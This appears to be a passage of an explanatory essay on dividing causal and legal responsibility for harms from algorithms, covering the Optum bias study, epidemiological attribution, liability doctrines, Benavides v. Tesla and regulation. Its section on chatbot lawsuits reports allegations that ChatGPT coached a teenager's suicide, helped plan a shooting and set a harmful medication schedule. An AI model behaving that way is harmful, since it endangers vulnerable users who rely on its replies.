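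The developer's change was the easiest to make. It kept the same patients, inputs and training method, and one company could make it for every customer. That is a strong reason to make the change first, but it is little evidence of how large the other causes were. A new prediction target would have left the $1,801 gap in spending unchanged. As one would expect of a fundamental cause, the gap would still have affected Black patients' treatment outside the programme and any later tool that used cost as a measure of need.

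Most of the disparity would not have occurred without the cost target, and the hospital could have prevented much of it without the developer's help. Unequal access to care was probably necessary for nearly all of it. These facts are not enough to determine whether the developer or the hospital contributed more.

### After the study

The case quickly became a dispute over these shares of responsibility. The score was Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that in October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators demanded that the company show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth replied that the score was only one of many factors in choosing patients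 and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. An industry analyst asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

The company was right that doctors could correct the score, and the 77 per cent figure supports its claim that better selection could have prevented much of the disparity. But the defence holds only if doctors corrected the score in practice, and they added less than one percentage point. The bias also appeared in Optum's own national data, so it was not peculiar to one hospital's habits. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found a similar pattern in a nationally representative survey, reported in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*.

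The researchers worked unpaid with Optum on a better target. It is less clear whether this changed the product hospitals bought. In his 2024 evidence, Obermeyer wrote that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use. At the hearing, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*, he testified that it was unclear whether this one was still on the market. He wanted public programmes to stop paying for scores that predict cost but are presented as predicting "health needs", and to require accuracy tests on independent data, overall and for protected groups.

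Such tests can be small. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared possible targets using the data from this case. Its method needed only a racially balanced sample of 1,024 records, 3 per cent of those available, to identify the target that produced the least bias. A hospital could run a check of that size before buying a score, which weakens the excuse that only the developer could have known about the bias.

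Other recent work concerns how care is funded. The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans, which cover many older Americans, using a formula that predicts spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) describes two alternative formulas that move payments towards fairer targets for minority groups without losing overall predictive accuracy. Unlike a new target for a hospital's score, these formulas would change the money available for care. Higher payments would narrow the gap in care only if the plans spent them on patients in those groups.

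Writers in 2026 still disagree about where the main failure lay. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in knowledge among data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders of health systems have the most direct influence, because they decide which tools to buy, how to use them and whether to monitor the results. The simulated enrolment figures give that argument some support, because they show that hospitals could have prevented much of the harm, though not that hospitals caused more of it.

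Hospitals still use predicted cost to choose patients. A trial record from UCLA describes a model, introduced in December 2024, that selects Medicare Advantage patients for extra support by their predicted costs. Each month the researchers take the 500 patients with the highest predictions and randomly assign half of them to the programme. This is a good test of whether the programme helps expensive patients, but it cannot measure the harm at issue in the 2019 study, because a sick patient whose care has always cost less than their illness warranted will not be among the 500.

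## Deciding a single case: from population figures to one victim

The hospital study estimates how many places Black patients lost, but it cannot show which patients lost them. A patient who sued would have to prove that the score, or how the hospital used it, probably kept them out of the programme. Most injury claims require this kind of proof, and a share calculated for a population is not enough to provide it.

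At the benefits agency with both flaws, ten claimants per 1,000 wrongly lose their payments. A sound model would have spared eight of them, so the attributable fraction for the model flaw is 80 per cent. If the flaw never protects anyone, it was necessary for eight of the losses and made no difference to the other two, but the rates do not show which two. The fraction therefore does not mean that the model caused 80 per cent of each claimant's loss.

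If all we know about a claimant is that she is one of the ten, there is an 80 per cent chance that the model flaw was a cause of her loss. This is the probability of causation, the chance that an exposure was a cause of a particular harm. Evidence about her case can change that probability. If the agency's records show that her score was no higher than a sound model would have given her, it falls to zero.

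Evidence of this kind can be better for software than for most causes of disease. The agency can run her claim through a corrected model, whereas a doctor cannot observe how a smoker's health would have turned out without cigarettes. If the new score is too low to stop a payment, the flaw was necessary for her payment to be stopped. The rerun is less conclusive if an official reviewed the claim, because nobody knows how that official would have treated a lower score.

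### Doubling the risk

In civil cases, claimants usually have to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of their harm. Where the only evidence is statistical, some courts have turned this standard into a test of relative risk (RR). The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is one half when the relative risk is 2, so above 2 the exposure probably caused the harm. An American appeals court applied this test in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects.

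At the benefits agency, the relative risk is 5 for the model flaw and 3.3 for the missing check, so the probabilities of causation are at least 80 and 70 per cent respectively. Both flaws meet the more-likely-than-not standard, so a claimant could win against both the developer and the agency.

An agency that skipped the check but had a sound model would narrowly avoid liability. Its wrongly stopped payments would rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a relative risk of exactly 2. The probability that skipping the check caused any one of them would then be 50 per cent, which is not "more likely than not". The agency's decision is the same in both situations, but whether it is liable under this test depends on what the developer did.

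Under the test, a small difference in relative risk can also decide whether every victim is paid or none is. At a relative risk of 1.9, the exposure accounts for 90 of every 190 harms, and no victim wins. At 2.1, it accounts for 110 of every 210, and all 210 victims win, including 100 who would have suffered the harm anyway.

### Why the formula gives only a minimum

The formula can understate the probability of causation. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, uses the example of smokers who are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Of 20 smokers with the disease, one would on average have developed it without smoking. Smoking may still have caused that person's cancer, by acting before some other cause could. The formula's 95 per cent is therefore the minimum probability that smoking caused the cancer of a smoker chosen at random from those with the disease.

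Broadbent criticises a South Korean Supreme Court decision, which held that statistics could not prove the cause of one person's lung cancer because the disease has many causes. He argues that the court confused proof that a cause is probable with proof that it is certain. But his minimum applies only if the relative risk is causal and nothing suggests that the claimant differs from the people in the study. If the relative risk is below 2, the statistics alone do not settle whether the exposure was probably a cause.

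The gap is the difference between excess and etiologic cases, as in the earlier example of the model and the clerk. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an exposure as a cause even if it only made the harm happen sooner, but comparing rates largely misses such cases.

Suppose an agency's model wrongly stops 20 claimants' payments at the end of February, and the payments stay stopped for the remaining ten months of the year. Without the model, a clerk would have stopped 6 of them on the same day and 10 more at the end of July, and the other 4 claimants would have kept their payments.

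| What would have happened without the model | Claimants | Months of payment lost because of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 4 | 40 |
| Loss five months later | 10 | 50 |
| Loss on the same day | 6 | 0 |

Over the year, 20 claimants lose payments with the model and 16 would have lost them without it. The relative risk is 1.25, so the formula gives an excess fraction of 20 per cent, which is the share of losses that would not have happened at all that year without the model. But without the model, 14 of the 20 losses would not have happened when they did, so the etiologic fraction is 70 per cent. A claimant who relied on the doubling test would lose her case, although the model was more likely than not a cause of her loss.

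Only the second fraction matches the probability of causation, and yearly totals aren't enough to estimate it. According to Höfler, epidemiologists would also need a biological model of how the disease develops, which they seldom have. An agency might have more success than epidemiologists by studying how quickly its clerks processed files before it had the AI model.

Another solution is to measure the time lost instead of counting victims. The 20 claimants lose 200 months of payments in total and would have lost 110 without the model, so the model accounts for the other 90. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) proves a similar result for deaths. An ideal study can correctly estimate the total years of life lost to an exposure, provided that the exposure never protects anyone. It cannot in general divide that total by age at death or cause of death without untestable assumptions.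 At the agency, too, the total of 90 months is much easier to establish than whether a particular claimant lost ten months, five or none.

### Full liability at a relative risk of 1.18

English law sometimes drops the requirement of probable causation. Enid Costello worked in the office of a steel drum factory in Ellesmere Port and died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The trial judge estimated that asbestos in the general environment gave her a risk of 24 in a million and that the factory added 4.39 in a million. The relative risk was 28.39/24, or about 1.18, and the factory's asbestos accounted for about 15 per cent of the total risk.

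Her family would have received nothing under the doubling test, but in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) the UK Supreme Court held the employer liable for the whole loss. The court relied on a rule the House of Lords created in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Scientists could not identify which employer's fibres had started the cancer, so every worker would have lost under the ordinary rule. The Lords decided that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

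In 2006 the Lords added that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, which would have been about 15 per cent of the damages in Costello's case. Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma within months. On the same medical evidence, the employer could therefore have owed none of the damages, 15 per cent or all of them, depending on the legal rule.

Lawyers could argue for a similar exception when nobody can tell whether a harm came from a flaw in a model's data or in its deployment. The argument is weaker for AI than for asbestos because the gap in the evidence is often avoidable. A developer can keep old versions of a model, and an agency can keep records of its scores. If a company failed to keep such records, a court could presume that it caused the harm, somewhat as the EU's new product liability directive does. This would avoid making every company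 that raised the risk pay in full.

### Modelling one event

A court can also work from the facts of the event itself. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) sets out a formal way to do this. It describes an event with a structural model, which lists the relevant variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. One rule might be that a payment stops if the score is above a threshold and no official objects. To test a possible cause, we change it and follow the rules forward to see whether the outcome changes. Under certain conditions, we may hold other facts fixed while we do so.

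Holding facts fixed shows that the model caused the claimant to lose her payment, even though the clerk would have stopped it later. The clerk never actually stopped the payment, and so is not a cause. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the model, the payment continues. A simple test that only removes the model would find that it made no difference, because the claimant would still have lost her payment by December.

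Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this test into a number. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the factor made the difference on its own. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter could change it, so each has a degree of 1/6.

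If a claimant's loss required both an inflated score and a missing check, k is zero and each flaw has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either flaw alone would have caused the loss, each has a degree of 1/2. The average share assigns half to each flaw in both cases. Degrees can total more than 1 because they measure how close each factor came to being decisive, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

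Degrees of responsibility also depend on how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose three officials see a proposal to stop a payment, and none objects. If one objection would have blocked the proposal, each official has a degree of 1. If the rules required two objections, each has a degree of 1/2. An agency could lower every official's degree by making its decisions harder to block.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency will drop its human checks. Officials would catch every error with the checks in place, but the model's errors would be decisive without them. The developer's degree of blame is then 0.1. If a careful developer would have put the chance at 60 per cent, blame by that standard is 0.6.

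Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) develop this idea for teams of people and AI systems in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They argue that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whichever party contributed most to an outcome. Their framework also considers what each party could reasonably be expected to know. This is closer to how courts think about negligence, but somebody still has to decide what a hurried official or a language model could be expected to know.

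*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), from the University of York, maps the tasks and duties around safety-critical AI. One worked example is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The map traces how the work of other people and organisations affected what the safety driver faced, but it does not produce percentages of responsibility. It is meant partly to stop an operator from becoming a "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for problems that others created.

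A structural model is only as reliable as its rules. Investigators can read the benefits software's threshold in its code, but they have no comparable rule for whether a driver would have looked up if the car had sounded a louder warning.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury had to decide questions of that kind in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

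Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' main arguments were that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

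None of the causal methods described so far would produce the 67–33 split from these facts. If either an attentive driver or a better-designed system would have prevented the crash, the driver's inattention and the system's design were each a full cause. Each would then have an attributable fraction of 100 per cent, a degree of responsibility of 1 and an average share of 50 per cent. The jury probably chose 67 and 33 because it thought McGee's conduct was worse.

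The split also treats the driver's inattention and the car's design as separate, although the design may have contributed to the inattention. A driver who believes the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road. If Autopilot's name or weak monitoring made McGee more willing to look for his phone, part of his 67 per cent is an effect of Tesla's decisions. This is the problem of mediation again, and a single pair of percentages cannot represent it.

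CBT News reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are 33 per cent of about $59 million and $70 million, so Tesla's share of the full $129 million or so in compensation was about $43 million. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate the victims, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

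Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber last updated the page on 9 July, when it filed a brief supporting Tesla.

Part of the appeal concerns whether Tesla can owe punitive damages when it bears only 33 per cent of the fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its brief that punitive damages are unavailable when a third party bears most of the fault. It adds that Tesla complied with industry standards and took steps to reduce misuse. The plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability, which requires a defective product but not negligence, and the Foundation points out that the jury therefore made no specific findings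 about Tesla's moral culpability.

That last point deserves more weight than the argument from how fault was split. A share of fault is relative, so a company could be reckless and still have a small share because someone else behaved even worse. Whether Tesla was reckless depends on what it knew and did, and McGee's phone is little evidence of that.

The split could also limit the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That cut would reduce the punitive damages only if the court used Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would give about $128 million. Three times the victims' full compensation would be $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

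### If the driver is the victim

Benavides was a bystander, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette University Law School points out. American states differ in how they treat victims who were partly at fault, and in most of them a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would collect nothing from Tesla. The table shows what a driver with losses of $10 million could recover from the manufacturer if nobody else was involved.

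| State's rule | Driver 67% at fault | Driver 45% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: reduce damages by the victim's share | $3.3 million | $5.5 million |
| Modified comparative fault: also pay nothing if the victim's share is above a limit of about half | Nothing | $5.5 million |
| Contributory negligence: pay nothing if the victim was at fault at all | Nothing | Nothing |

Most states use some version of modified comparative negligence. Florida adopted it in 2023, after the Key Largo crash. Only a handful of states still use contributory negligence, and courts often apply it differently in product cases.

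Under the modified rule, the same defect can cost a manufacturer tens of millions of dollars when it kills a bystander and nothing when it kills the driver. Near the limit, a small difference in a jury's judgement decides whether the manufacturer pays at all. If a system's typical victim is its own user, the developer can pay nothing by persuading juries to put slightly more than half of the blame on users. Blaming the driver has worked for Tesla before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame.

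Most such cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over the death of Genesis Mendoza, a 31-year-old Californian whose Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, notes that the judge had allowed claims that Tesla misled drivers. California uses the pure comparative-fault rule, so Mendoza's own fault would have reduced his family's damages without cancelling them. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. The settlement terms are confidential, so neither the death claim nor the brother's injury claim produced a public division of fault.

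### Dividing fault between technology companies

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in harming a young woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first of its kind. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta liable for 70 per cent and Google for 30 per cent, according to the Daily Journal. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google's YouTube.

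The case concerned the design of social media platforms rather than a language model, but it raised the same difficulty. Her depression and anxiety developed over years in which she used both companies' products, and no experiment could show how she would have fared if she had used only one company's. The two shares total 100 per cent, so nobody else received one, even though the harm may have had other causes. As with average shares, the result depends on which parties are included.

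A Los Angeles judge refused to set the verdict aside, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported Meta's appeal in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

Causation is likely to matter even more in lawsuits over chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that it will decide claims for negligence and wrongful death, and notes that courts may not treat a language model as a "product" subject to strict liability.

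In one prominent case, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the company's reasons: that Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

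The first reason shows that Raine was already at risk. That is consistent with his dying even without the chatbot, but also with its harmful replies completing a sufficient cause of his death. The second reason is relevant because a chatbot can protect a user, but it can also endanger the same user in another conversation, so a hundred good replies do not show that a later bad one made no difference.

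OpenAI also argues that Raine misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of service. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said it ignored their claim that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. Misuse is an argument about fault, so even if a jury accepted it, ChatGPT could still be a cause, and California's rule would normally reduce the damages by Raine's share of the fault. A jury might also consider how much a company can expect of a suicidal teenager.

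Population evidence would help little here. The odds ratio of about 1.7 in the invented case-control study described earlier would imply a minimum probability of causation of a little over 40 per cent. That would fail the doubling test, and it would also be a poor guide to a user whose chatbot had discussed methods of suicide. A court has the transcripts, which show exactly what the chatbot wrote but not what the user would have done after a different reply.

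A single set of conversations can lead to separate cases about different harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Daily Journal (2026) explains that a case in a California state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while one in a federal court concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state one. The answers could differ because, for instance, a chatbot might have strengthened a delusion about his mother without affecting his decision to kill himself.

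A widow is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Some of OpenAI's defences could succeed even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also invokes the constitutional right to free speech, a defence the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

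Medical cases may offer clearer chains of events. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her medication before she died. An expert could compare that schedule with a safe one. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says the chatbot's advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Deciding his case requires estimating when he would otherwise have seen a doctor and whether that would have been soon enough.

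The number of cases is growing quickly. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. The judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a verdict in the coordinated cases may be a long way off.

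### When nobody can prove the shares

Courts have several ways to compensate a victim when they cannot measure what each party contributed. The oldest is joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. Florida largely abolished this rule in 2006. If it had still applied to the Key Largo crash, the plaintiffs could have sought the full $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

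Under this rule, a victim does not need an exact division of responsibility, and if one party cannot pay, the other parties bear the loss instead of the victim. But a rich company with a small share of the responsibility may have to pay for everyone. If the benefits model's developer went bankrupt, the agency would have to compensate all the claimants whose losses it helped cause, including those whose losses also depended on the developer's flaw.

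Sometimes the victim cannot identify who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired negligently towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. The court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula. Decades later, few of the women could show which company's pills their mothers had taken, so the court allowed them to collect from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

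Courts could divide liability for DES by market share because the pills were equally dangerous, but AI models differ in how often they cause harm. Suppose one developer has 60 per cent of a market and causes 1 harm per 1,000 uses, and another has 40 per cent and causes 4 per 1,000. For every 1,000 uses across the market, the first causes 0.6 harms (27 per cent of the total) and the second causes 1.6 (73 per cent). A market-share rule would still charge the safer developer 60 per cent of the damages. Courts could weight each share by the model's rate of harm, if they had reliable rates. They will seldom need to do this for chatbots, because they can usually identify the product the victim used from account records.

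Compensation can also rise with the probability of causation. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer pays part of the full amount once the probability that radiation caused the cancer reaches 20 per cent, and the full amount at 50 per cent or more. This avoids the abrupt change at a relative risk of 2. Some workers receive money for cancers that radiation did not cause, and others receive less than their loss for cancers it did cause, but the total paid is closer to the harm radiation caused.

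A pooled fund can remove the dispute over who caused a harm. In the United States, a tax on each dose of certain vaccines pays for a programme that compensates people for recognised injuries without proof of fault. In Britain, a levy on insurers pays people with mesothelioma who cannot trace a liable employer or its insurer. A fund for AI harms could pay wrongly treated claimants quickly. But if every developer paid the same levy, none would save money by making its model safer. The levy would therefore have to reflect each developer's record, which would bring back part of the problem of measuring shares of responsibility.

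### How people assign blame

Where the law lets a jury divide responsibility, the division also depends on how people judge humans and machines. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a car shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the car less than the human.

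The Key Largo crash fits this pattern, although a single verdict is very weak evidence for it. McGee had dropped his phone and gone through a stop sign, which may alone justify giving him the larger share of responsibility. But if the pattern holds among jurors, manufacturers will tend to pay less when their systems fail alongside a careless user, which is when driver monitoring is supposed to help.

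In *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation*, however, Liu and Du found that people assigned more blame to automation and its creators for a crash the automation caused than to a human for a similar crash the human caused. They also thought the victim of the automation's crash deserved more compensation. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' finding, since Liu and Du compared crashes with different causes, while Awad and colleagues found their effect when both parties had made mistakes. Together, the studies suggest that a developer's share may depend heavily on whether its lawyers can point to an error by someone else.

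People will also blame the software. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that participants held AI systems and humans causally responsible, and blamed them, to a similar degree for the same task in AI-assisted bail decisions. A court cannot collect damages from a program, so any share a jury would give "the AI" has to go to a developer, a deployer or both. Jurors who agree that the model was mostly to blame could still disagree about who should pay.

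## Choosing whom to regulate

A court decides who should pay for a harm that has already happened, whereas a regulator decides whose conduct to change so that fewer harms happen in future. The party that causes the most harm is not always the best one to regulate. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example of earthquakes, which nobody can yet prevent, although a government can reduce the damage by enforcing strict building codes.

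### When the largest cause is the wrong target

The benefits example has mostly covered claims that encounter one or both flaws. A regulator is responsible for all claims, including those that encounter neither. Suppose claims across the country divide as follows.

| Situation of the claim | Share of all claims | Payments wrongly stopped per 1,000 such claims | Contribution to the national rate |
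|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flaw | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Model flaw only | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Deployment flaw only | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both flaws | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |

The national rate is 3.5 wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 claims. If every model were sound, the rate would fall to 1.3, preventing 2.2 wrongful stops per 1,000 claims. If every agency checked its high scores, the rate would fall to 2.0, preventing 1.5. Both repairs together would prevent 2.5. The model flaw is a larger cause than the deployment flaw whether we use population attributable fractions (63 per cent against 43) or average shares (46 per cent against 26).

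Real rules do not reach every case. Suppose a rule that developers must correct their scores reaches only half of the claims with inflated scores, because some agencies run old versions and some developers have gone out of business. Suppose also that a rule that agencies must check high scores reaches 90 per cent of unchecked claims, because ministers can instruct the agencies directly. The rule for developers then prevents half of 2.2 harms per 1,000 claims, or 1.1. The rule for agencies prevents 90 per cent of 1.5, or 1.35, so it is the better choice even though it addresses the smaller cause.

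The avoidable fraction, the share of harms that such an imperfect rule would prevent, is 31 per cent (1.1/3.5) for the model rule and 39 per cent (1.35/3.5) for the deployment rule. The model rule would have to reach more than 61 per cent of its claims to prevent more harm than the deployment rule, so the regulator's time is better spent finding out what share of its claims each rule would reach than measuring the two causes more precisely.

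Multiplying by the rule's reach works only if the rule either repairs a claim completely or leaves it alone, and misses no particular kind of claim more than another. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009), in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, use a more general formula, the potential impact fraction:

(Σ p × RR − Σ p′ × RR) / Σ p × RR,

where p is the share of the population at each level of exposure before the intervention, p′ is the share afterwards and RR is the relative risk at that level. For the four rows of the table, the relative risks are 1, 3, 2 and 10. The deployment rule changes the shares from 40, 30, 10 and 20 per cent to 49, 48, 1 and 2 per cent. The sum falls from 3.5 to 2.15, which again gives 39 per cent. The same formula can handle an intervention that only reduces an exposure, such as one that persuades smokers to smoke less.

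Popova and colleagues estimated that smoking accounted for 1,408,252 days of acute hospital care in Canada in 2002. They then modelled four remedies: a 10 per cent price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors. Together these would have saved 33,307 days, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The saving was small partly because the remedies were modest. The researchers assumed that each of the three aimed at individuals would reach 40 per cent of its target group, and a much larger tax might have saved far more days. Still, an official who expected these remedies to save all the days attributed to smoking would have overestimated the saving by a factor of about 42.

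### Evaluating remedies instead of ranking causes

Some health researchers think policymakers should stop dividing outcomes among causes. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* (Frakt, Jha and Glied, 2020) criticises influential studies that assign percentages to the causes of health. These studies typically attribute 10 to 20 per cent to medical care and most of the rest to behaviour and social circumstances.

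Besides ignoring interactions, such percentages do not show how much anyone can change. Diet and exercise contribute to obesity, for instance, but most attempts to change them have had little success. The percentages also go out of date. In the 1980s, researchers attributed AIDS deaths entirely to behaviour, because medicine could do little. Now that effective treatment exists, Frakt and colleagues regard an AIDS death as at least partly a failure of the health system. Similarly, if the developer offered a corrected model and the benefits agency kept the old one, much of the responsibility for the old model's errors could shift to the agency.

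They want governments to test interventions and act on the results. *Ranking Preventive Interventions from Different Policy Domains* does something like this for the Netherlands, ranking more than 50 cost-effective measures rather than risk factors. The measures that improve health the most while also saving money include taxes on junk food and sugar, which a health ministry might not find from a list of diseases.

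*Population Health Science* argues that researchers can rarely randomise family income or the built environment, so a policy that trusts only randomised trials will overlook them. Frakt and colleagues also accept well-designed studies without randomisation, which answers part of the objection. The same bias could still affect AI regulation. A developer can test a new version of a model in an afternoon, while a new right of appeal may take years to evaluate, so a regulator who waits for equally good evidence on both will keep favouring changes to the model.

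*Population Health Science* is less convincing when it argues that medical care matters little because it explains only a tenth to a quarter of the variation in health within rich countries. The share of variation that a factor explains does not measure how much of the outcome it causes, as the dispute over stem cells and cancer showed. Frakt and colleagues cite work attributing 40 to 50 per cent of the gains in longevity since the mid-twentieth century to health care.

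Testing interventions does not show which to test first. Frakt and colleagues admit that their advisory committee could not agree whether to start with housing, education or health care. Attributable fractions can help set the order, because a remedy for a flaw cannot prevent more harm than the flaw causes, unless the remedy also affects something else.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher and his collaborators proposed a rule that lets research funders avoid such arguments. Their "fair-share principle" gives each disease research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Kitcher wanted to correct the neglect of diseases that mainly affect poor people. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, shares that aim but argues that the principle goes wrong when funders apply it to the usual statistics.

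Those statistics come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which attributes every death to one cause, usually a medical condition such as an infection or a tumour. When someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the study counts the death under HIV, so that death does not add to the case for new antibiotics. Because the listed diseases account for 100 per cent of deaths, no deaths are left to attribute to smoking or poverty. Research on helping people quit smoking would reduce heart disease and several cancers, but it does not fall under any single disease's budget.

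A regulator could make the same mistake with an incident database. If investigators recorded one cause for each wrongly stopped payment and wrote "model error" whenever the score was too high, a budget divided in proportion to the recorded causes would give no money to checking how agencies are staffed. Wang would keep the principle as a starting point if the statistics included social causes, but somebody would have to choose which ones, and that choice would affect everyone's share.

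### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose the agencies handle a million claims a year, of which 3,500 end in a wrongly stopped payment. The rule for developers costs £220,000 and prevents 1,100 losses, which is £200 per loss prevented. The rule for agencies costs £2.7 million in officials' time and prevents 1,350, which is £2,000 per loss prevented. Developers are therefore the cheapest cost avoiders, even though their rule prevents fewer losses.

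This comparison leaves open whether the agencies should also have a duty. If the two rules miss claims independently of each other, together they prevent 1,910 losses. Adding human checks thus prevents 810 more losses than the developers' rule alone, at about £3,300 each. The agencies should add the checks if a wrongly stopped payment does £5,000 of damage, but not if it does £3,000. At £3,000, the checks would be worth having only if there were no rule for developers.

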